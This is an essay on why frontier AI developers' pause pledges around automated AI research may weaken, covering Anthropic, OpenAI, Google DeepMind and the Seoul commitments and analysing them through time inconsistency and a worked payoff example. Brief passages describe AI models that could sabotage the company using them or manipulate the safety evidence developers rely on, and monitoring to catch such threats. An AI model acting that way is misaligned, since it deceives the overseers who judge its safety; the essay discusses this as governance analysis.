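# Why AI developers' pledges to pause weaken as automated AI research approaches

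## What developers have promised to do when AI can do AI research

Writers on AI policy use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developing a new model takes a long training run on a great many chips, as well as researchers and engineers to write the code, choose the experiments and interpret the results. Several frontier developers now expect AI systems to take over much of that human work. They regard this change as dangerous, and since 2023 they have published promises about what they will do when it comes. They mostly promise to add protections, and in some circumstances to slow down or stop.

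Companies made these promises voluntarily and in advance, and critics doubt that a developer will still want to keep one when it applies. Judging that doubt requires knowing the terms of the promises, which are much narrower than "we will stop if it gets dangerous".

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human involvement. Developers are approaching it gradually. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in its autumn 2026 stock-market filings that its use of AI was already accelerating its research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the most advanced form, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a model designs and trains a more capable successor, which then does the same, and so on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that present models cannot do this unaided but may be able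 to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He called full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Automated AI research is dangerous for two reasons. First, Anthropic reasons that it could very quickly bring on all of the several other threats listed in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), including AI that helps people make biological weapons and AI that sabotages the company using it. Second, once AI systems do much of the research, they may also produce the analysis a company relies on to judge whether those same systems are safe. Anthropic recommends that developers at that stage treat much of the key evidence as possibly manipulated.

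Developers have mostly handled these worries by setting a threshold in advance, a level of AI research ability at which the developer says it must act. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its policy that February, described the principle as one of "conditional, or if-then, commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain thing, then certain safeguards must be in place. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree on what would count as dangerous later. A pause pledge is a promise to stop or delay development at the threshold, either outright or until some condition is met. Pausing differs from "pacing", a word that became common in 2026 and that Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, explain as somehow slowing progress towards fully automated AI research.

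### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

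Anthropic's threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration if it continues.

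"Double" means two years' progress in one year. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer uses three times as much computing power for training as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer moving at double speed gains 81-fold in a single year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the input does not reliably yield twice the progress. Anthropic also decided in July that a steady pace does not count, so if AI tools speed research up while other factors slow it down by as much, the company stays below the threshold no matter how much of the work its models do.

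On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner, it based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any current model had shown the doubling. In a safety document dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a forecast, but they show how much the trigger depends on the company's judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic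 risk from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against the 2 that the policy names, and that most of the researchers involved on both sides still leaned towards "not yet".

Once they have decided, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It lists things that the company plans to do whatever its rivals do:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from theft by the best-resourced attackers;
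- log all critical development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff and its own models;
- assess systematically whether Claude behaves as intended;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outside hackers whom it pays to look for them.

Anthropic also promises to publish reports on all this, subject to outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding than these plans. Under the recommendations, a developer at the threshold should make a strong argument that its models won't make any user, thief or malicious employee significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

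Anthropic's promise to delay is in an appendix about competitors and covers two situations. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a model over the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make the strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can already make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

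If Anthropic has two rivals close behind it, one careful and one careless, neither promise requires it to delay. The promise for a leader does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the promise to match its rivals does not apply because one of them is not containing the risk. If the careless rival were several years behind, it would no longer count, and Anthropic would have to match the careful one. One careless close rival is therefore enough to remove Anthropic's duty to delay.

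Uncertainty, like a careless rival, can keep Anthropic's promises from applying. One promise requires "clear" evidence and the other "strong" evidence, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The promise that applies when Anthropic leads can also lapse because delay lets rivals catch up. The duty ends once Anthropic believes its lead is no longer significant, whether or not it has contained the risk. The policy gives no figure for a significant lead.

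None of this prevents a pause. Anthropic writes in the same appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises do not cover, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The clarification does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and a company with no policy would have the same freedom.

Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decisions on risk and any resulting development plans. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the risk anyway, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. The board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, provided that Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it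 takes effect. An amendment may be coming, as UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reported that the company was considering changes to preserve human control over the development of its models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised in early November a report on where the company stands in relation to the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

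### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a plain pause pledge. In the April 2025 text, which OpenAI may have revised since, the company tracks AI self-improvement as one of several dangers, with a level called High and a more serious one called Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The earlier sign of this is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The later sign is a jump of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

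Under the same framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system at a High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, and it must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's, under which the duty ends when Anthropic loses its lead. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

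Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, defines "critical capability levels" for AI research. A model reaches the higher level if it could, at roughly comparable cost, fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. In response, the framework calls for tighter security against theft of the model and an internal review of the written case for its safety before release. The company warns that some protections do little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. This is softer than OpenAI's pledge to halt, and the framework does not appear to contain a firm promise to stop.

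All three companies had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the outset. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for what rivals do, which makes this the strongest pledge the big developers have made jointly. But each company sets its own thresholds, and nothing stops it from changing them. The commitments do not single out AI research as a danger, so they cover it only where a company's own thresholds do.

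### Two statements from the end of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for legislation to slow AI development (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. After the last reason he added in brackets: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

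Taken literally, that sentence goes further than Anthropic's policy, because the stop depends only on what Amodei and his colleagues believe about safety. It would apply even if a careless rival were a month behind and the worry about authoritarian states were as strong as before. Under the policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay if a careless rival is close. Amodei did not say which would prevail if the two conflicted, and only the policy has the board's approval. The sentence also lacks a trigger that anyone could check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice if it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop. The objection seems right about the wording of Amodei's essay. People can keep believing that safe AI is possible despite a lot of bad news, because there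 is always another method to try.

OpenAI also published a statement at about the same time, saying it would "rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. It called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. The statement ranks two outcomes, but it doesn't specify what would count as giving up control or who would decide that the point had come.

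The rest of the statement is more concrete, though it consists of proposals. OpenAI wants the industry to agree on successive capability thresholds and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each one. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it describes as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Perplexity has one advantage over Anthropic's trigger, because it measures a model directly, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how fast a whole company would be moving without AI. But it doesn't measure how well a model does research, which is the ability people fear. OpenAI also complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies hold to comparable standards, and said that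 its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

### Three kinds of promise

| Pledge | Trigger | Promised action | Way out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, when it leads | Model over the AI research threshold, no rival close | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Loss of a significant lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
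| Anthropic's policy, when rivals are careful | Every close rival able to argue that it has contained the risk | Delay until its protections match theirs | One careless rival at or near the threshold | The same two people |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 text | Fully automated AI research | Halt until it has specified safeguards for that level | Lower requirements if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or his appointee |
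| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 text | Automation of any AI research team at Google | Tighter security, review before release | Failure of other developers to adopt similar measures | Internal governance bodies |
| Seoul commitments | Risk over the company's own limit, with no adequate remedy | No development or deployment | The company's power to redraw its limit | Each company |
| Amodei's sentence | Loss of belief that safe AI is possible | Stop | None stated | Amodei and colleagues |
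| OpenAI's statement | Superintelligence at the price of human control | Not building it | None stated | Not stated |

Only the two statements of late 2026 promise to stop outright when a trigger is met, with no condition that would excuse the developer from stopping or let it start again. They are also the vaguest entries in the table. Companies that have described their triggers more exactly have attached more conditions to what they promise to do.

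The most common pause pledge is a promise to stop until safeguards exist. OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical threshold is the clearest example, and the Seoul commitments work in much the same way. The developer expects to resume, so the strength of the pledge depends on who judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and in every framework the developer judges its own. The complaint in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic's recent delay of a training run, is that the pause lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, "and Anthropic decides what satisfied means". Anthropic also promises this kind of pause if it leads other developers, but only for as long as it stays ahead.

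Some promises to stop depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is one, and Google DeepMind's caveat about adoption by others in effect makes its promise another. Such promises can be useful, because two companies that each fear being the only one to stop can both gain from saying "I will if you will", and neither could safely say anything stronger. The Tech Trenches essay was therefore too quick to dismiss an earlier Anthropic offer, to slow down if every rival did, as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". But these promises require that each company can check on the others, and OpenAI's complaint suggests that at present they cannot.

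All three kinds of promise can fail without anyone openly breaking them. A developer that has promised to stop outright can go on believing that the time to stop has not come. One that has promised to wait for safeguards can accept weaker ones, and one whose promise depends on rivals need only point to the least careful of them. In each case, the people who decide work for the company that would be harmed by stopping.

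Developers made these promises when automated AI research was still some way off and promising required little sacrifice. Anthropic has now determined that it has reached its threshold. It is unclear whether a company will still think its promise is worth keeping when the time comes to act on it.

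## What time inconsistency is, with a worked example

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when he makes it but no longer best when the time comes to act, even though nothing unforeseen has happened in between. People often drop plans because something surprises them, but a time-inconsistent planner can foresee everything correctly and still not do what he planned.

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a man who has a fixed amount to spend over several years and draws up the best spending plan he can. Strotz concluded that if the man is free to reconsider later, he will generally not follow the plan, even if his expectations about his future wants and means all come true.

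The trouble comes from how the man discounts the future. He values a pleasure less the more days away it is, whatever its calendar date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he counts a pleasure today at full value, one tomorrow at 50 per cent and one the day after at 45 per cent. On Monday, 10 units of pleasure on Tuesday are worth 5 to him and 15 units on Wednesday are worth 6.75, so he plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the 10 units are worth the full 10 and the 15 units, still a day away, are worth 7.5, so he takes the 10. He changes his mind even though he has learned nothing new and still discounts in the same way.

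Strotz proved that a planner avoids this only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra day of waiting cuts the value of a pleasure by the same proportion. Many people don't seem to discount this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller, earlier one as it gets close.

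A man who knows this about himself can precommit, which means arranging things so that his later self can't abandon the plan, or faces a penalty if he does. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus telling his crew to tie him up and ignore his pleas, and mentioned that he took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. Or the man can drop the ideal plan and choose the best one he will actually follow. If he doesn't know this about himself, he keeps making plans and breaking them.

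Executives may well discount the future in this way. But a pause pledge can be time-inconsistent even if the people who make it are perfectly patient, because outsiders act on what they expect the developer to do.

### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* how expectations alone can cause time inconsistency. The background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize presents this as the article's key insight and applies it to decisions such as setting tax rates. Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is about houses.

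A government would like nobody to build on a certain flood plain, but if houses do go up there, it would rather pay for expensive dams and levees than let them flood. Suppose it announces that it will never build flood defences. If people believed the announcement, no sensible person would move to the plain, and the government would get the outcome it likes best without spending anything. But people can work out that if enough of them build there, the government will want to protect the town and will put up the defences. So unless a law forbids it, they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees.

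Nobody in this example makes a mistake. The residents predict the government correctly, and the government does the best thing available to it at each point. Kydland and Prescott assume that it takes the whole future effect of each decision into account. They argued for binding policymakers by rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". The problem can also arise without a conflict of interest. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that complaints about government are easy to explain when the ruler is greedy or citizens want different things, and that the 1977 result was surprising because the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

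The formal vocabulary runs opposite to everyday usage. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in every period, the policymaker chooses the best action, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that later decisions will be made the same way. In the flood example, building the dams is therefore the consistent policy, even though it is the worse one. The better plan, never to build them, is inconsistent because the government would abandon it once the houses were there.

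In a two-period model, let x be what the residents do in the first period and π what the government does in the second. By the time the government chooses π, x is already fixed, so the government weighs only the effects of π from then on. A government choosing π at the outset would also count the effect of π on x, multiplied by the value of a change in x, and on the flood plain this product is large. The two methods give the same answer only if the product is zero, either because the residents ignore future policy or because their choices don't affect anything the government cares about.

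An obvious remedy is a fixed rule, and the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the rule for floods as "no flood relief, period". But announcing the rule isn't enough, because people have to believe the government would stick to it after the houses were built, and they had good reason to doubt that.

Patents, which Kydland and Prescott also discuss, are a closer match for a pause pledge. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, so the government would gain by breaking its promise. The flood plain policy is meant to deter people, whereas a patent encourages them to do something useful now in return for something the government will later have reason to withhold. A developer that pledges to pause is in the same position. Legislators may hold back a strict law because of the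 pledge, and researchers worried about safety may take a job at the company. The developer gets these benefits before it has to keep its promise. Governments mostly keep their patent promises because inventors can go to court. Most pause pledges give outsiders no such claim, and the developer can usually amend the text.

### A worked example

The following developer is invented, and so are all the figures. The unit doesn't matter as long as it stays the same. Four quantities describe the developer's situation when one of its models reaches the threshold:

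- The gain from continuing, G, is what the developer earns by going on instead of pausing. Here G = 60.
- Its own risk, D, is the part of the expected harm from continuing that the developer itself would bear. Here D = 15.
- The cost of breaking, B, is what it loses by breaking its pledge, for instance through lost trust or departing staff. Here B = 10.
- The benefit of being believed, S, is what it receives before the threshold because others trust the pledge. Here S = 50.

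The baseline is a developer that never makes a pledge and continues when it reaches the threshold. Continuing is worth 60 − 15 = 45 at that moment, so a developer that pauses gives up 45 relative to this baseline.

| What the developer does | Result if others believe the pledge | Result if others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Never pledges | 0 | 0 |
| Pledges and pauses | 50 − 45 = 5 | 0 − 45 = −45 |
| Pledges and continues | 50 − 10 = 40 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

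Before the threshold, the developer compares the payoffs in the middle column. Pledging and pausing yields 5, more than never pledging, so an honest pledge is a good plan. Pledging and then continuing would yield far more, but only if outsiders did not expect it.

When the threshold arrives, the developer has already received the 50 and keeps it whatever it does next. Pausing is now worth 0 and continuing is worth 60 − 15 − 10 = 35, so a developer acting in its own interest continues.

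Outsiders can do the same calculation in advance. If they know roughly what G, D and B will be, they expect the developer to continue, so they give it nothing for its promise. S falls to 0, pledging and continuing now yields −10, and the developer does better not to pledge. Because it remains free to change its mind, it ends up with 0 when it could have had 5.

At the threshold, continuing is worth G − D − B to the developer and pausing is worth 0, so it pauses only if G − D − B is zero or less. In other words, **a pledge holds only if B is at least G − D**. The benefit of being believed is not in this rule because, however large it was, it gives the developer no reason to keep the promise. Any later losses from breaking the promise belong in B.

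S still matters at the outset, when a pledge is worth making and keeping if S is larger than G − D. A pledge is time-inconsistent when G − D lies between B and S, as 45 lies between 10 and 50 in this example. If G − D were above 50, an honest developer would have no selfish reason to make the pledge. If it were 10 or less, the developer would keep its word without any special arrangement.

If B rises to 45, pledging and continuing yields 50 − 45 = 5, the same as pausing, so the pledge holds if the developer keeps its word when the two are equal. With any higher B, pausing is strictly better. Outsiders can see this, so they believe the pledge, S is 50, and the developer gets its 5. It never incurs the larger B because it keeps its pledge. The developer should be willing to give up as much as 5 for an arrangement that raises B, just as Strotz thought it reasonable to give something up to restrict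 one's own future choices.

The same developer would have kept the same pledge earlier on. Suppose that two years before the threshold someone asks it to hold back a model for a few months, when G is only 5 and D is 2. Continuing is then worth 3, less than the 10 it would lose by breaking its word, so it waits. Observers learn only that B is at least 3. In general, a kept pledge shows that B was at least as large as G − D at the time, which is weak evidence that the developer will keep its pledge when G − D is fifteen times as large.

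The pledge would also hold at the threshold if the developer's own risk were much higher. With G still at 60 and D at 55, continuing is worth 5, again less than 10. But D includes only the harm the developer itself bears. If continuing carries an expected harm of 300 to everyone in the world, and the developer bears 15 of it, pausing is clearly right for the world, but the developer still continues. Doubling the total to 600 would change nothing unless the developer's share also rose. The problem is less severe for the most extreme risks, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the executives too. Whether they count that in D depends on how likely they think it is.

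Outsiders in the table either believe the pledge or don't, but real ones are usually somewhere in between. Suppose they half believe it and give the developer 25. Pledging and then pausing leaves the developer with 25 − 45 = −20, while pledging and then continuing leaves it with 25 − 10 = 15. A developer that intends to pause gains from pledging only if it receives more than 45, while one that intends to continue needs only more than 10. So at middling levels of trust, a developer that intends to break the pledge has more reason to make it than one that intends to keep it.

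The example's simplifications mostly make the pledge look stronger than it would be. The developer decides only once in the example, but a real pause lasts for months, and the developer has to find it worthwhile every day. The example also treats B as a known number, though nobody can know in advance how much harm breaking the promise will do to the developer.

### Five things that look like time inconsistency

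When a company drops a pledge, critics tend to say it was lying, and the company tends to say circumstances have changed. Either may be right, and so may several other explanations, since they all fit the visible facts that the company made a pledge and later did not pause.

A developer may abandon its plan to pause because it has learned something new. Suppose that when the invented developer made its pledge, it expected its own risk at the threshold to be 55, which would make pausing the better choice. A year later it finds a reliable way of catching sabotage by its models, lowers its estimate of its own risk to 15, and carries on training. The philosopher Gauthier (1994), who defends sticking to one's assurances in *Assure and Threaten*, accepts that people may reasonably change their minds when the situation turns out to be significantly different from what they had reasonably anticipated.

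The best evidence here would be a forecast, written at the time of the pledge, of what the developer expected to gain and risk at the threshold. Anyone could then compare it with what happened. If the forecast was accurate, the developer can't blame new information for its decision to continue. For example, it can't cite close rivals if everyone who drafted the pledge expected them. Where no forecast exists, outsiders can check whether the company reacts to bad surprises as readily as to good ones. If every discovery turns out to favour continuing, the discoveries probably aren't driving the decision.

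Some developers never intend to keep their promises. For example, a chief executive might announce a pause pledge in the week that a parliament debates a strict AI law. The company's three-year budget, which the board approved that month, schedules training runs through the date it expects to reach the threshold, and nobody has thought about what the staff would do during a pause. This company gets the same 40 as a developer that meant its promise and later changed its mind. The two differ in what their leaders intended at the start, so the useful evidence dates from then: budgets, internal messages, and contingency plans or the lack of them.

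The company's attitude to B is also informative. Increasing B from 10 to 45 raises the payoff from 0 to 5 for a developer that wants to be believed and would honour its pledge, and lowers it from 40 to 5 for one that has fooled everybody and plans to continue. So a developer that fights every proposal to make its pledge enforceable gives some reason to doubt that it meant the pledge, though people who mean their promises may also want room for the unexpected. Strotz thought that risk and uncertainty were the main reason people don't bind themselves more often.

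Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A weak-willed board meets on the day a model crosses the threshold and agrees that pausing would be best for the company overall. That evening a rival releases a well-reviewed model, and the directors panic and approve the next training run. A week later most of them regret it. A time-inconsistent board would have concluded at the meeting that continuing was best, and would feel no regret.

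A compulsory delay would help distinguish these two boards. If the directors had to wait thirty days before approving a run, the weak-willed board would probably calm down and pause, while the time-inconsistent board would recalculate and get the same answer. A delay would also help people who discount like Strotz's spender, because they choose patiently as long as the temptation is some way off. If a developer keeps going after long, calm deliberation, the more likely reason is that G − D is larger than B.

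The people who decide may also have changed. Suppose three founders make the pledge, but before the threshold arrives, the company sells shares to the public and two of the founders leave. The new directors, who never liked the pledge, vote to continue. The founders still think the plan is as good as it ever was, but they have lost control of it. Votes and resignations can help show whether this is what happened. The change of personnel explains the result if the remaining founder votes to pause and the newcomers outvote her, but probably not if she votes to continue too.

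A change of preferences and a change of decision-maker can be hard to tell apart. Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared him to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls an estate until he dies and the next one takes over. On that view, every case of time inconsistency is a change in who decides. The distinction is still useful for companies because the remedies differ. A charter that kept the founders in charge would protect the pledge against new directors, but not against founders who had come to prefer continuing. Outsiders have to allow for both possibilities. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of government administration immediately alters people's expectations about future policy.

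Finally, the pledge's condition may not have been met. For example, a developer might promise to pause when its model reaches a certain threshold, provided it is at least a year ahead of every competitor. If it is only four months ahead at that point and continues, it has kept its promise, even if the public remembers only that it promised to pause. Confirming this requires the dated text of the pledge and evidence about the lead that doesn't come from the developer.

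In a harder version of this case, the pledge originally required a lead of three months, and the developer changed this to a year shortly before it reached the threshold. The condition was not met under the new wording, but now the change itself needs explaining. The earlier explanations are all possible again: the developer may have learned something, may never have meant the original pledge, may have new directors, or may have become less willing to pause as the time to do so approached. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is a real case where these explanations need to be told apart.

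### Can a board intend to pause if it knows it will not want to?

A board that has done the arithmetic knows that it will be better off continuing when it reaches the threshold. Can it honestly promise to pause? In *The Toxin Puzzle*, the philosopher Kavka (1983) devised a story that isolates this difficulty.

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A perfectly reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. The money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you can keep it even if you change your mind.

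The obvious ways of earning the million don't work. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, then at midnight you don't intend to drink. If you try to really intend it, you notice that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. A contract that would ruin you if you failed to drink would give you a reason to go through with it, but the billionaire has forbidden such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Kavka concluded that intentions, like beliefs, are only partly under our control. Evidence limits what we can believe, even when a belief would be profitable, and reasons for acting limit what we can intend. Here the million gives you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink once the afternoon comes.

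The pause pledge closely matches Kavka's puzzle. The million dollars corresponds to S, which arrives early and depends on intentions, and the day of illness corresponds to the 45 that the developer gives up by pausing. One difference is that the drinker has no reason to drink, while the board would have some reason to pause, because of its own risk of 15 and the 10 it would lose by breaking its word. But those reasons are too small to make it pause. If Kavka is right, it seems that a board that knows this in advance can say it will pause, and can wish that it would, but will have great difficulty intending to.

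This would narrow the gap between a time-inconsistent pledge and an insincere one. A board can make a time-inconsistent pledge in good faith if it hasn't worked out how it will see things at the threshold, like the spender who doesn't yet know that he breaks his plans. Doing so is much harder once someone has shown the directors the numbers. It is therefore reasonable to ask a board whether it has estimated its own G and D at the threshold and, if it has and still promises to pause, why it expects to keep that promise.

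One good answer would be that the choice won't be its to make. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, discusses a different constraint on intending, that you can't intend to do something while believing you probably won't do it. He tests it on a man called Ted. An evil genius has long arranged for Ted to swallow any nearby toxin unless it would kill him, so Ted is sure that he will drink the billionaire's vial. He has no reason to drink it, but he also has nothing to gain from resisting, so he might as well intend to drink it and collect the million. On this account, the rest of us can't intend to drink because we confidently expect not to.

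A board is better placed than Kavka's contestant because it is free to arrange outside incentives. It could sign a contract with heavy penalties for continuing, or hand the decision to someone with no stake in continuing. It would then have grounds to expect a pause and could sincerely promise one.

Some philosophers think no such arrangement is necessary, because a rational agent can simply stick to a good plan. Gauthier argues for this with a story adapted from Hume. Suppose my crops will be ready next week and yours in two weeks. We each do better if we harvest both fields together, and you will help me next week if you expect me to help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, and I don't care about you either way. Once you have helped me, helping you would be work with no benefit to me. You know this, so you don't help me, and we both harvest alone and do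 worse.

Gauthier thinks that I have got my reasons wrong. I should compare whole courses of action that I can actually choose, not ask only which action is best from the moment of acting onwards. I can choose to give you a sincere assurance and honour it, or to give none and harvest alone. I may end up breaking a sincere assurance, but I can't plan to do so from the start, because giving one includes intending to keep it. Of the courses open to me, assuring you and then helping you is the best, and that gives me a reason to help when the time comes.

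Edward McClennen defended a related view called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best as a whole and then carries it out, even at points where she would otherwise prefer to depart from it. She does not need to bind herself in advance or give anything up to do so. In the worked example, a resolute developer pledges, pauses and collects its 5, with B still at 10. McClennen's argument is attractive because resolute agents do better, by their own standards, than agents who reconsider at every step.

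The standard reply is that these results come from being resolute, or from others thinking you are, and that you already have them when the time comes to act. At three in the afternoon the million is in the bank, and drinking the toxin would only make you ill for a day. You had a good reason to form the intention last night, but that doesn't give you a reason to carry it out now. Gauthier considers an objector who presses this point and adds that it might well be useful to make yourself believe you have a reason to keep your word, though the belief would be false. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) later criticised both Gauthier's and McClennen's answers to the puzzle.

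The dispute seems open for a person, but the standard reply looks stronger for a company. Gauthier's argument concerns a single agent who wants her life as a whole to go well and can look back on the benefits of having been trusted. A company's directors and shareholders at the threshold may not have enjoyed those benefits, and the directors may think their job is to do the best they can from now on. Outsiders also have no scanner to read a board's intentions, and a resolute board would say the same things as one that has fooled itself.

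Some people keep their word even when it hurts them, and some of them run companies. Gauthier mentions people who place sufficient value on keeping their word among those who would do better than his farmer. In the worked example, that value is part of B, since a director who would be ashamed to break the pledge loses something by breaking it. Whether we call this resolve or a loss, predicting what a developer will do depends on how large it is compared with 45 and whether the people who feel it will still be in charge.

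Even a developer that fully accepted Gauthier's reasoning would break its pledge if the gain from continuing were large enough. On Gauthier's view, as MacIntosh (2022) describes it, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. The developer in the example passes this test, because it gets 5 if it pledges and pauses and 0 if it never pledges. The test is looser than the condition that B must be at least G − D, because it requires only that S be at least G − D. With S at 50 and D at 15, the test fails once G, the gain from continuing, rises above 65.

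## Does the gain from continuing grow as the threshold nears?

The invented developer kept its pledge when its gain from continuing was 5 and broke it when the gain was 60. The example simply assumed that the gain would rise. The argument for expecting such a rise has four premises:

1. Automated research makes later progress faster.
2. The speed-up is largest when a developer is at or just past the threshold.
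3. The developer captures much of the resulting value.
4. Its leaders know this when they decide whether to pause.

A pause only delays progress, so its cost depends on what the developer would have earned in the meantime. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and each year's progress raises its earnings by half. If it pauses for a year, it earns 100 the next year instead of 150 and loses 50. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a year's work would raise earnings by half twice, to 225, so the same pause costs 125. The company loses more if a rival overtakes it during the pause. But the developer's own risk may grow too, so G − D may not rise even if all four premises are true.

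### The feedback loop

Researchers measure software progress as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of the same ability takes half as much computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more of the research, and the research yields better algorithms. They ask whether the loop is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

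Good ideas also become harder to find, which works against the loop. The return to research measures the balance between these two forces as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency roughly doubles research effort. Progress then speeds up by itself if the return is above 1, because each doubling comes sooner than the last, and slows down if the return is below 1.

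Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and that, with constant effort, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. With a return of 1.5, growing effort more than makes up for this, and successive doublings take about 12, 8.5, 6 and 4 months. With a return of 0.5, they take about 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. A six-month pause at the start loses half a doubling in either case. By the fourth doubling, the same pause loses almost one and a half doublings with a return of 1.5 and less than a fifth of one with a return of 0.5. So even full automation increases the progress lost to a pause only if the return is high enough.

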